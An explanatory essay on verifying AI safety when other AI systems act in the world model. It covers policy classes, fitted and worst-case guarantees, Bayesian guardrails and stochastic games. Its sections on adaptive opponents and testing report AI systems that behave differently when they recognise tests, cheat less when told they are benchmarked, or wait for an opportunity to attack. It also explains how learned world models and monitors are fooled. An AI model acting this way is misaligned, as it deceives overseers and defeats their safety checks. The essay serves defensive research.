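# Modelling other AI systems as agents inside a verified world model

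## What it means to put another AI system in a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a mathematical argument that bounds the harm it can do. The name and the common design come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers. They object that developers mostly check AI systems by searching for inputs that produce bad behaviour and fixing the failures found, which cannot show that no failures remain. They note that users found ways round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through several months of detailed evaluation.

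Their alternative has three parts. The **world model** is a mathematical description of how an AI system's surroundings respond to what it does. The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The **verifier** is a procedure that proves whether the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. The AI system being checked is the **verified system**. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road, the weather, the car's components and the other traffic. The specification might limit the probability of a collision, and the verifier would check whether the driving software stays under that limit.

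An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. A **policy** is a rule that maps what an agent has observed and done so far to what it does next, possibly with some randomness. A world model takes the current state of the world and the verified system's action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A specification assigns every pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. An ordinary simulator would return one distribution instead of a set, and this difference matters a good deal once the surroundings contain other AI systems.

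A verifier can inspect each output of the verified system before it takes effect, but it cannot do this for an AI system that somebody else runs. The proof can account for that other system only through the world model.

### What the model has to cover

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects of the verified system and its environment that bear on the specification, "conservatively overapproximated" where feasible. A model is **sound** if it includes everything the real system can do, even if it also includes things the real system can't do. Technically, each real state corresponds to one or more states of a simpler model, and the model allows a matching step for every step the real system can take. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a model that specifies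 only that a temperature is below 50, which can be accurate without being exact.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat people as especially hard to model, because a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself amount to a generally intelligent system. They suggest using **nondeterminism**, which means leaving a choice open in the model, with no probabilities attached, so that a proof must cover every option. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to validate the specification for every combination. In a single sentence, they extend this approach to other highly complex systems.

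AI agents surely fall under that phrase, but the paper gives no separate method for modelling them. "Other AIs" come up in its discussion of testing, as attackers that try to break a system's safety measures and may be better than any tester at finding dangerous inputs. The worked example on translating computer code includes a threat model in the world model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. The example on self-driving cars includes behaviour models of the other agents on the road, which, according to the paper, would likely be probabilistic and partly learned from data. The paper gives no rule for choosing between these quite different approaches when the other agent is an AI system, perhaps one more capable than the people who write the model.

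The standard objection to the framework, made by Andrew Dickson in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that its proofs concern a simplified picture of the world and never the world itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* grants this, but answers that a model is sound as long as the truth is among the possibilities it allows. It adds that a monitor can compare incoming observations with the model at run time and hand control to a more cautious backup when they disagree. Its example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how closely the springs match real rubber, but a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted.

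Monitoring for departures from the model is a fair answer for rubber, but another AI system may match the model for a year and depart from it once, when doing so benefits it, and a monitor that detects this afterwards is too late. The same worry applies to a calculation in the paper. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, a proof over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1−δ)ⁿ, or about 90% when δ is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the bound δ must hold at every step. An opponent that searches for states in which the model is wrong can push the real error rate far above what engineers measured in its absence.

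Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to doubters that the frightening scenarios assume an AI system that can plan reliably in the real world, so accurate models of the world must be possible. It follows that something could have such a model, but not that a human verifier could have it in readable form and early enough.

### The guarantee

Write π for the policy of the verified system and σ for the policy of the other system. The **policy class** Σ is the set of policies that the world model allows the other system to follow. The guarantee then reads:

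for every σ in Σ, Pr(violation | π, σ) ≤ ε

The probability that the verified system's run violates the specification is at most the tolerance ε, whichever policy in Σ the other system follows. The designer fixes π first, and the bound must then hold for every σ in Σ, so the claim already allows for another system that has studied π line by line.

Now let Σ′ contain all of Σ and some further policies. A proof over Σ′ is also a proof over Σ, and it is safer because it leaves the real system fewer ways to do something that the model omitted. The claim is also harder to meet. The highest probability of violation over Σ′ is at least as high as over Σ, so a π that passed against Σ may fail against Σ′.

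At one end, Σ contains a single policy, a **fitted behavioural model** that the modeller estimated from records of the other system's behaviour. At the other end, Σ contains every policy the other system could physically carry out, and a bound that holds for all of them is a **worst-case guarantee**. In intermediate cases, the modeller has some statistics but can't justify a single distribution. The modeller can then use a **credal set**, which is a convex set of probability distributions, such as every distribution that puts attacks on between 0.1% and 3% of days.

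Safety in this sense is easy to achieve if the system doesn't have to do anything. A guarantee is **vacuous** when it is true but useless, either because its bound is near 1 or because only an inactive system can meet it. The easiest way to make a model sound is to have it allow everything, but such a model will often support only vacuous guarantees.

### A gateway with three settings

Suppose a verified system runs a gateway, a program that handles outside requests for a company's records, and the requests come from another AI system. Each morning the verified system picks the gateway's setting for the day. The specification allows up to a 1% chance that the other system accesses a confidential record that day.

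On "closed", the gateway serves no requests, so its value and harm are both 0. On "checked", the gateway is worth 7 and serves any request that carries the right three-digit code. The code is fixed and was drawn at random from the 1,000 possibilities. An attacker can try 20 codes a day, so it has a 20/1,000, or 2%, chance of finding the right one. On "open", the gateway is worth 10 and requires no code, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time.

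| Setting | Value | Fitted model (attacks on 0.5% of days) | Worst case, 20 guesses a day | Worst case, five guesses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checked | 7 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Open | 10 | 0.45% | 90% | 90% |

The fitted model uses past records, which put attacks at 0.5% of days, so "open" leads to harm with probability 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.45%. That is under the tolerance, so the verified system chooses "open" and gets the full 10. The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on the 0.5% attack rate. If attacks come on more than about 1.1% of days, "open" exceeds the tolerance, and another system that learns the gateway is open has a strong reason to attack more often than before.

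The worst case drops the 0.5% altogether. Σ now contains the policy "attack today", against which "open" fails at 90% and "checked" fails at 2%. Only "closed" passes. The guarantee is valid but vacuous, because the gateway does nothing.

Then the engineers change the gateway so that it accepts only five guesses a day. Σ still contains every policy, however hostile, that uses at most five guesses. The probability of harm on "checked" falls to 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and "checked" passes with a value of 7. Any limit up to ten guesses would also have made "checked" pass. The limit has no effect on "open", where there is no code to guess. In the model, the state of the world includes a counter of how many guesses the other system has used, and after the fifth, "guess again" is no longer among its options.

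The 0.5% figure holds however clever the attacker is, because intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a random number. It does depend on the code being really random, on nobody leaking it, and on one attacker not being able to pose as ten customers with five guesses each. Engineers can check these assumptions because they concern the gateway and the people who run it, whereas the fitted model depends on how the other system will behave in the future.

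The time span also matters, because the specification covers one day but the code stays the same from day to day. An attacker making five guesses a day has a 15% chance of finding the code within 30 days, and will have tried every code after 200. Changing the code each morning keeps the risk on any given day at 0.5%, but the risk over 30 days is still about 14%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This shortens the period each proof must cover, but small daily risks still accumulate.

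### Who might be on the other side

Which column of the table a verifier may use depends on what anyone can establish about the other system, and the cases differ widely.

The other AI system may be a copy of the verified system. Then the developer has its code and weights and could, in principle, run it to see what it does. But the copy receives different inputs from the original. It also shares any flaws in the verified system, so both may fail at the same time. If an opponent such as a rival company or a hostile state operates the other system, its code is secret, but its aims may be fairly clear.

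A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and records of its good conduct are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises the features that mark a test and behaves accordingly. A modeller who fits σ to records of such a system has fitted only its test behaviour. For a system of unknown origin, there may be no records at all. A request reaching the gateway could come from any of the systems above, including a stolen copy in an opponent's hands. Σ then has to be large, unless the gateway itself imposes a limit, as it did with the five guesses.

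### The ARIA programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state research funder, supports the framework through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. In early 2024 the programme planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA described this gatekeeper as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In that design the dangerous system sits behind the gatekeeper, and the verifier has access to all its output. The systems that need a Σ are those outside the gate, which nobody has agreed to check.

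In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning strand. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had exceeded his expectations and would probably acquire the needed skills by default. He argued that the money was better spent on a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, whose uses include "auditable multi-agent systems". Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

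In the second version of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tooling and judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme, which runs to the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its specifications may set an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the plan changed because progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. This makes it hard to defend a world model whose policy class contains only the well-behaved products of a few known companies.

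Proofs in the new strand include a model of the attacker. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Such a threat model is in effect a policy class for the attacker. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's grant notice, *ARIA*, each team will receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a red team with AI tools will attack the results. This will test each threat model in practice, but only against the attacks the red team thinks of.

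ARIA has so far backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. For theoretical work, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funds teams that include specialists in imprecise probability, the mathematics behind credal sets, and asks them to soundly overapproximate a wide range of application domains. Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, funds work on secure interaction between AI agents in untrusted environments, according to the grants site fundsforNGOs.

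## Predicting another AI system from its behaviour

To build a fitted behavioural model, the modeller logs what the other system did in each situation s and estimates σ̂(b | s), the probability that it takes action b there. In the simplest case this is the share of past visits to s on which it did b. The world model already gives the probability of each next state when the verified system does a and the other system does b, so the modeller can average over b:

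P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ̂(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

After this step the other system is another source of chance in the model, like the weather. The verifier fixes π and solves a set of linear equations in which each state's probability of eventual violation is the average of the probabilities of the states that may follow it. States that already violate the specification have probability 1. Software can solve these equations for models with millions of states.

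The errors are also manageable if the other system sticks to one policy. If σ̂ is off by at most η at every step, the computed probability of violation over n steps is off by at most nη. Estimating rare behaviour takes a lot of data, though. After 1,000 independent days without an attack, a modeller can say with 95% confidence only that the daily attack rate is below about 0.3%, because a system attacking at that rate would still go 1,000 days without an attack about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million days without an attack. The 0.5% attack rate in the gateway example was this kind of estimate.

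All of this assumes that the policy behind the records is also the policy that the verified system will face.

### An opponent that adapts

The clearest evidence on adaptation comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself, and during training it uses its own neural network to predict its opponent's replies. Its behavioural model of an opponent is therefore fitted to its own play.

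Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Unlike KataGo, the adversary therefore had the right model of its opponent.

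The first adversary needed 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then prohibited the harmful passes and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. It still won 95.7% when KataGo made 4,096 search steps ("visits") per move and 72% at ten million. KataGo is well beyond the best human players at both settings. The adversary itself plays Go badly enough that most amateurs beat it.

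Anyone judging by KataGo's record against strong opponents would have given it almost no chance of losing to a player this weak, and that estimate would have been right until somebody trained the adversary.

A natural defence is to add the attack to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each defended program.

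| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary | KataGo-style program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made attack positions (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 visits |
| The same, with more such training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 visits |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 visits |

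The program that went through nine rounds beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but then lost to a new one trained with less than 5% as much compute as the program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but that defences against known attacks fail against the next one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which human players can handle easily.

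More search sometimes helped the defender. One adversary's win rate fell from 81% when the defender used 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, but another, trained with about a quarter of the compute used to train the defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536. All of these attackers could query the program at will, which a secretive developer might prevent. But Go should be a favourable case for the defender, because the opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the defender plays far better than any human.

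These experiments are now two to four years old, and the basic finding has held. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as evidence of flaws in programs of this type. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the method to games where the players partly share an interest. In these games a naive adversary ruins the game for both sides, which shows nothing about the victim, so the researchers required each adversary to play sensibly from its own point of view. These adversaries still found weaknesses. One victim assumed that the two agents would always pass each other clockwise, and both got stuck when its partner did otherwise. Training against such adversaries made the policies more robust.

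The pattern looks much the same in computer security. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes AI attackers that read each patch an AI defender wrote and broke in again in nearly every round. The rounds belonged to continuing sessions, so they show how one adaptive contest tends to go, not the results of a hundred independent trials.

### Behaviour under test

Deceptive alignment is a problem for any modeller whose records come from tests. Those records are evidence about σ(b | s, test), but the proof depends on σ(b | s, real use). More tests make the estimate of the first more precise but give no information about the second.

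Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run.

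Models can recognise tests more often than their written mentions of them suggest. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, yet nothing suggests that they are unaware of it. An earlier benchmark asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of six models distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 for every model. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model referred to being tested too often for the results to mean much.

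The newest measurements of evaluation awareness come from late 2026. Anthropic scores its models with an automated audit in which an investigator with interpretability tools reads each transcript. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A modeller needs that information to correct a fitted distribution.

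The limited evidence on direction is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, a distribution fitted to Fable 5.2's runs with the extra line would understate its cheating without the line by a factor of almost five.

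OpenAI's researchers found the opposite error. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of the coding tool Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs, against 5% to 24% of real ones, and they seem to have done worse because they guessed wrongly what the test measured. They succeeded in 61% of the runs where they identified the aim, but in only 23% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

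Deployment logs avoid part of the problem, but a developer has them only for its own models and not for a rival's. They also don't cover opportunities that a system has not yet had.

### Misleading the world model

So far the mistake has been in σ̂. If the rest of the world model is also machine-learned, another system can attack it directly by supplying inputs on which it predicts badly.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that type commands into a computer. Before running a command, such an agent can use a learned world model to predict the result, and go ahead only if the prediction looks harmless. In the paper's opening example, a clean-up script reads a folder's location from a system variable and deletes the folder's contents. The world model predicts the result as if the variable exists, but on the real machine it doesn't, and the script wipes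 a directory of system programs.

The researchers assumed that an attacker could influence the agent's commands. They had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven weaknesses, and ran them all in an isolated test machine with a 30-second limit. Then they asked two publicly available world models, Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, to predict the output and the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The table gives the share of scripts whose output each model predicted exactly.

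| What the script exploits | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Code that resembles a familiar routine but differs | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions to the model hidden in the script | 96% | 55% |
| Long computations | 48% | 31% |
| Results that depend on chance or timing | 31% | 9% |
| Details of software versions | 41% | 9% |
| The state of networks, clocks and devices | 5% | 11% |
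| Very long outputs | 25% | 16% |
| All scripts | 48% | 23% |

An exact match is a strict standard, and a model can fail it harmlessly by getting the time of day wrong, so these aren't rates of dangerous error. The models did much better on exit codes, with 91% and 77% correct. But Qwen-AgentWorld got the exit code right for 97% of scripts that finished cleanly and only 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. When scripts were allowed an hour to run, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases, and the Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts. An attacker could therefore tie up a machine with a script that looks quick.

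Imgrund and colleagues regard several of these weaknesses as fundamental. No program can predict the running time of every other program, because such a predictor would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Randomness causes a different kind of error. In one script, three processes race to write the letters X, Y and Z. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the order XYZ, but the machine produced YXZ. A sound world model, in the sense of the previous section, would return all six orders, and the verifier would have to accept every one. The same approach works for running time if the model allows for "never finishes", or if the machine stops every script after 30 seconds. These problems arise when a model gives one answer where the framework requires a set.

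Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, point out that even without an attacker, a planner searching for good actions will tend to favour those whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the planner's choices are not average cases. Errors can also carry forward from one prediction to the next. In a small experiment by Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, the effect of an attack on one type of learned model grew by a factor of 2.26 as the model predicted further ahead, but it shrank in a stand-in for another type.

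### Systems that predict each other

A capable other system will probably have a model of the verified system as well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from its choices. Suppose that the agent can handle goals made of n successive steps, and that its chance of success is at least (1−δ) times the best possible. For an event with probability P, the recovered estimate is off by at most

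√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an even-chance event is at most 0.07. For an event with probability one in 1,000, the error can be as high as about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent knows much about rare events. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything and that the environment's probabilities never change. A frozen verified system comes closer to meeting the second assumption than one that keeps learning.

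If systems A and B each predict the other, A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on what B expects A to do, and so on. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match, while B wins if they differ. If A predicts that B will show heads, A shows heads. B can work this out and show tails, which makes A's prediction wrong. Simulation doesn't end the regress, because if A runs B's program to see what it will do and B's program runs A's, neither ever finishes.

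Economists studied this problem long before it concerned AI. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) models players of a repeated game who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs assign some positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses, a condition called a **grain of truth**, then each player's forecasts converge on the truth. Play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

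The grain of truth also limits the total error. For a yes-or-no event such as "attack today", the expected squared errors of the daily forecasts add up to at most ½ ln(1/λ) over all time, which is about 7 when λ is one in a million. This would be an excellent guarantee for weather forecasting, but it is weak for safety because a system that behaves well for ten years and then attacks once, against a forecast of near-certain peace, adds only about 1 to the total.

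The condition is also hard for both players to meet at the same time. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) considered cautious beliefs, meaning ones broad enough to cover the usual strategies and simple variations on them. He found that in a large class of games, if each player plays a best response to such a belief, at least one of them uses a strategy that the other cannot learn to predict.

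Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. To benefit from a prediction, a player has to act on it, and the opponent sees that action and may change its next move in response.

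These theorems concern players who keep learning and optimising, so a verifier can avoid part of the difficulty by keeping π unchanged. The other system then faces a fixed target, and the regress stops after one step. But the modeller's records predate π's deployment, so they show how the other system responded to something other than π. If the developer later updates the verified system, the old records lose their relevance again.

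*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a way for two agents to reason about each other fully without contradiction. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random. (A program that never halts needs a slightly more careful rule.) A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists.

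In matching pennies, A asks the oracle whether B shows heads with probability above ½ and shows heads if the answer is yes. B asks the same about A and shows tails if the answer is yes. If B showed heads more than half the time, the oracle would answer yes to A, and A would always show heads. The oracle would then answer yes to B, and B would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming that B shows heads less than half the time leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both players must therefore show heads with probability exactly ½. At that probability the oracle can randomise its answers, and it must do so evenly. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game.

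No program can implement a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that one such oracle is **limit-computable**. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can calculate in advance when it will have settled. They used the oracle to build a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that same class, so those beliefs always contain a grain of truth.

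Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended the construction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class, and they recover Kalai and Lehrer's convergence for known repeated games. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also reach consistent mutual prediction, but with idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their surroundings.

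The contradiction therefore comes from requiring each agent to give definite answers within its own computing power, not from mutual prediction itself. The solution is of little use to a verifier because it requires unbounded computation and promises accuracy only in the long run. The reflective-oracle agents also consult the same oracle, which a hostile system has no reason to do. Even when play converges to an equilibrium, that equilibrium can be very harmful.

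### Keeping several theories at once

A good Bayesian reply to much of this is to keep a set of theories instead of relying on one σ̂, include theories in which the other system adapts or lies, and update the probability of each on new evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to build such a forecaster, which they call Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own, and they argue that a system can understand agents without being one. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes and block the action if the estimate exceeded the tolerance.

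The mathematics appeared in an earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). Averaging over theories could hide a dangerous one, so the paper bounds harm using the most harmful theory that is still plausible. Let w₀ be the prior probability of the true theory and w its probability after some observations. If the true theory generates the data, 1/w doesn't rise on average with each observation. A standard inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, w never falls below δ·w₀. So the guardrail can keep every theory whose current probability is at least δ·w₀ and take the highest harm that any of them predicts. With probability at least 1−δ, the true theory is among them and the bound holds. The observations needn't be independent, which matters when the other system reacts to what it sees.

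If w₀ is one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, the guardrail must consider every theory with a probability of at least one in 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to a system that has never misbehaved. Three theories might start with these prior probabilities: "harmless", 90%; "attacks at random on 0.5% of days", 9.9%; "waits for a good opportunity and then attacks", 0.1%. After 1,000 quiet days with no such opportunity, the probability of the random attacker has dropped from 9.9% to about 0.07%, while that of the waiting attacker has risen slightly, from 0.1% to 0.11%. The waiting theory predicted the same quiet days as the harmless theory, so no number of them can count against it.

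The method therefore covers the waiting attacker only if somebody included it among the theories with a probability above the threshold. This is hard because "a good opportunity" can mean many different things. If the modeller splits the 0.1% evenly among 10,000 specific triggers, each gets one in ten million, which is below the threshold of one in 100,000. The threshold should have been δ times the prior of the *true* theory, which nobody knows. Lumping the triggers together solves that problem, but the guardrail then has to treat every promising day as the day of the attack. On the gateway's "open" setting, its harm estimate would be 90%, the same as in the worst case.

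Updating the probability of every theory that might describe a capable AI system is also computationally infeasible, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the result. The guardrail's estimate of harm would then come from a learned model, which an adversary could probe for errors as Wang and colleagues probed KataGo.

The Bayesian approach is still the best way to predict a system from its behaviour. It can rule out the random attacker with a few years of data, and the assumptions behind its bound are explicit. Ruling out the waiting attacker requires evidence that is more likely under one of the two remaining theories than the other, such as what goes on inside the system, or how it behaves when given a staged opportunity to attack that it can't tell from a real one.

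## Treating the other system as an adversary that can play any strategy

A verifier that covers every policy in Σ needs neither records of the other system's behaviour nor prior probabilities, because it doesn't have to estimate how likely each policy is. The waiting attacker is one of the policies in the set. The verifier treats safety as a game in which the verified system tries to keep the probability of a violation low and the other system tries to raise it, whatever its real aims.

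Lloyd Shapley introduced the mathematics for this approach in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In a **stochastic game**, both players choose an action in the current state, and the next state is then random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions. The verifier uses the same world model P(s′ | s, a, b) as it would with a fitted behavioural model, but assumes the other system takes the most harmful action b instead of averaging over its possible actions.

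### A game worked by hand

Suppose a company keeps its records on two servers, A and B, and the opponent starts each day either outside the company's network or inside it. From outside, it can wait or try to break in, which works 10% of the time. From inside, it can lie low or search one server for a confidential record.

The verified system can scan one server a day, and neither player knows the other's choice in advance. If it scans the server that the opponent is searching, it throws the opponent out before any harm is done. If it scans the other server, the opponent finds a record with probability 40% and otherwise stays inside. The specification allows a 5% chance that the opponent finds a record within three days.

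Let v_k(s) be the probability of a violation from state s with k days left, when both sides play as well as possible. It is 0 when no days are left. For earlier days,

v_k(s) = min_x max_b Σ_a x(a) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) · v_{k−1}(s′)

where x(a) is the probability with which the verified system chooses action a, and v counts as 1 once the violation has happened. The verifier starts from the last day and works backwards.

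With one day left, an opponent outside the network can do no harm, because a break-in would come too late. An opponent inside would find a record 40% of the time if it knew which server the verified system would scan. The verified system's best choice is to pick the server to scan by tossing a fair coin. The opponent then picks the unscanned server half the time, so it succeeds 20% of the time.

Suppose the opponent is inside with two days left. A successful scan puts it outside with one day left, which is worth 0 to it. A missed scan is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The coin toss makes these equally likely, so being inside is worth their average, 0.26. If the opponent is outside, it has a 10% chance of getting in with one day left, so being outside is worth 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The same steps give the next row.

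| Days left | Opponent outside | Opponent inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 26% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 28.8% |

The verified system starts with the opponent outside and three days to go, so the worst case is 4.4% and the system passes.

The coin toss and the time limit are both essential. If the verified system scanned on a fixed timetable, an opponent that had read its code would always search the other server, and the worst case would be 10%. Over 30 days the worst case is about 53%, and with no time limit it is 100%, because the opponent can keep trying until it succeeds.

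### Why the bound holds against any intelligence

Suppose one day is left and a coin flip decides the scan. If the opponent searches server A with probability q and server B with probability 1−q, its chance of success is 20% whatever q is. This holds whether it chose q by instinct, by simulating the whole company or by some method that no person would understand.

The argument extends backwards by induction. Suppose no opponent can beat the table with k−1 days left. Then with k days left, no action gives an opponent a better chance of success than the table's entry, because that entry is the result of the best action. Mixing actions doesn't help, because it gives an average of their results, which can't exceed the largest. Memory, learning and knowledge of π don't help either, because an opponent that uses them still chooses among the listed actions.

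Even an agent of unlimited intelligence can do no better than optimal play, which the verifier already assumes. Verification therefore doesn't require modelling the other system's mind or deciding whether it has one.

The opponent's intelligence could still matter if it made the model's probabilities wrong. The coin must be unpredictable to the opponent. The 10% chance of a break-in must also be an upper limit for every technique that anyone might invent, and a success rate measured on past burglars wouldn't establish that. The gateway's random code doesn't have this weakness.

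### What the calculation costs

Checking a given π is easier than finding a good one. Once π is fixed, the opponent is the only player left, and the verifier solves a linear programme whose size is proportional to the model's.

When there is a deadline, the verifier finds the best π by filling in a table like the one above. If the players move at the same time, it solves a small linear programme for each state and day. Without a deadline, the problem's difficulty is harder to classify. Anne Condon showed in *The Complexity of Stochastic Games* (1992) that when players take turns, the correct answer to the question "is the value above one half?" always has a short proof, whether it is yes or no. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find that answer in polynomial time, though practical methods often work well.

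The number of states is usually a bigger obstacle than the algorithm. A model that records 50 yes-or-no facts about the world already has 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵.

So far both players have known the whole state, and planning is much harder when the verified system can't observe all of it. If it can't tell whether the opponent is inside, it must base its actions on everything it has seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning under partial observation with a deadline is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that without a deadline no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with at least a given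 probability. Both results are for a single planner facing chance, and adding an opponent can only make the problem harder.

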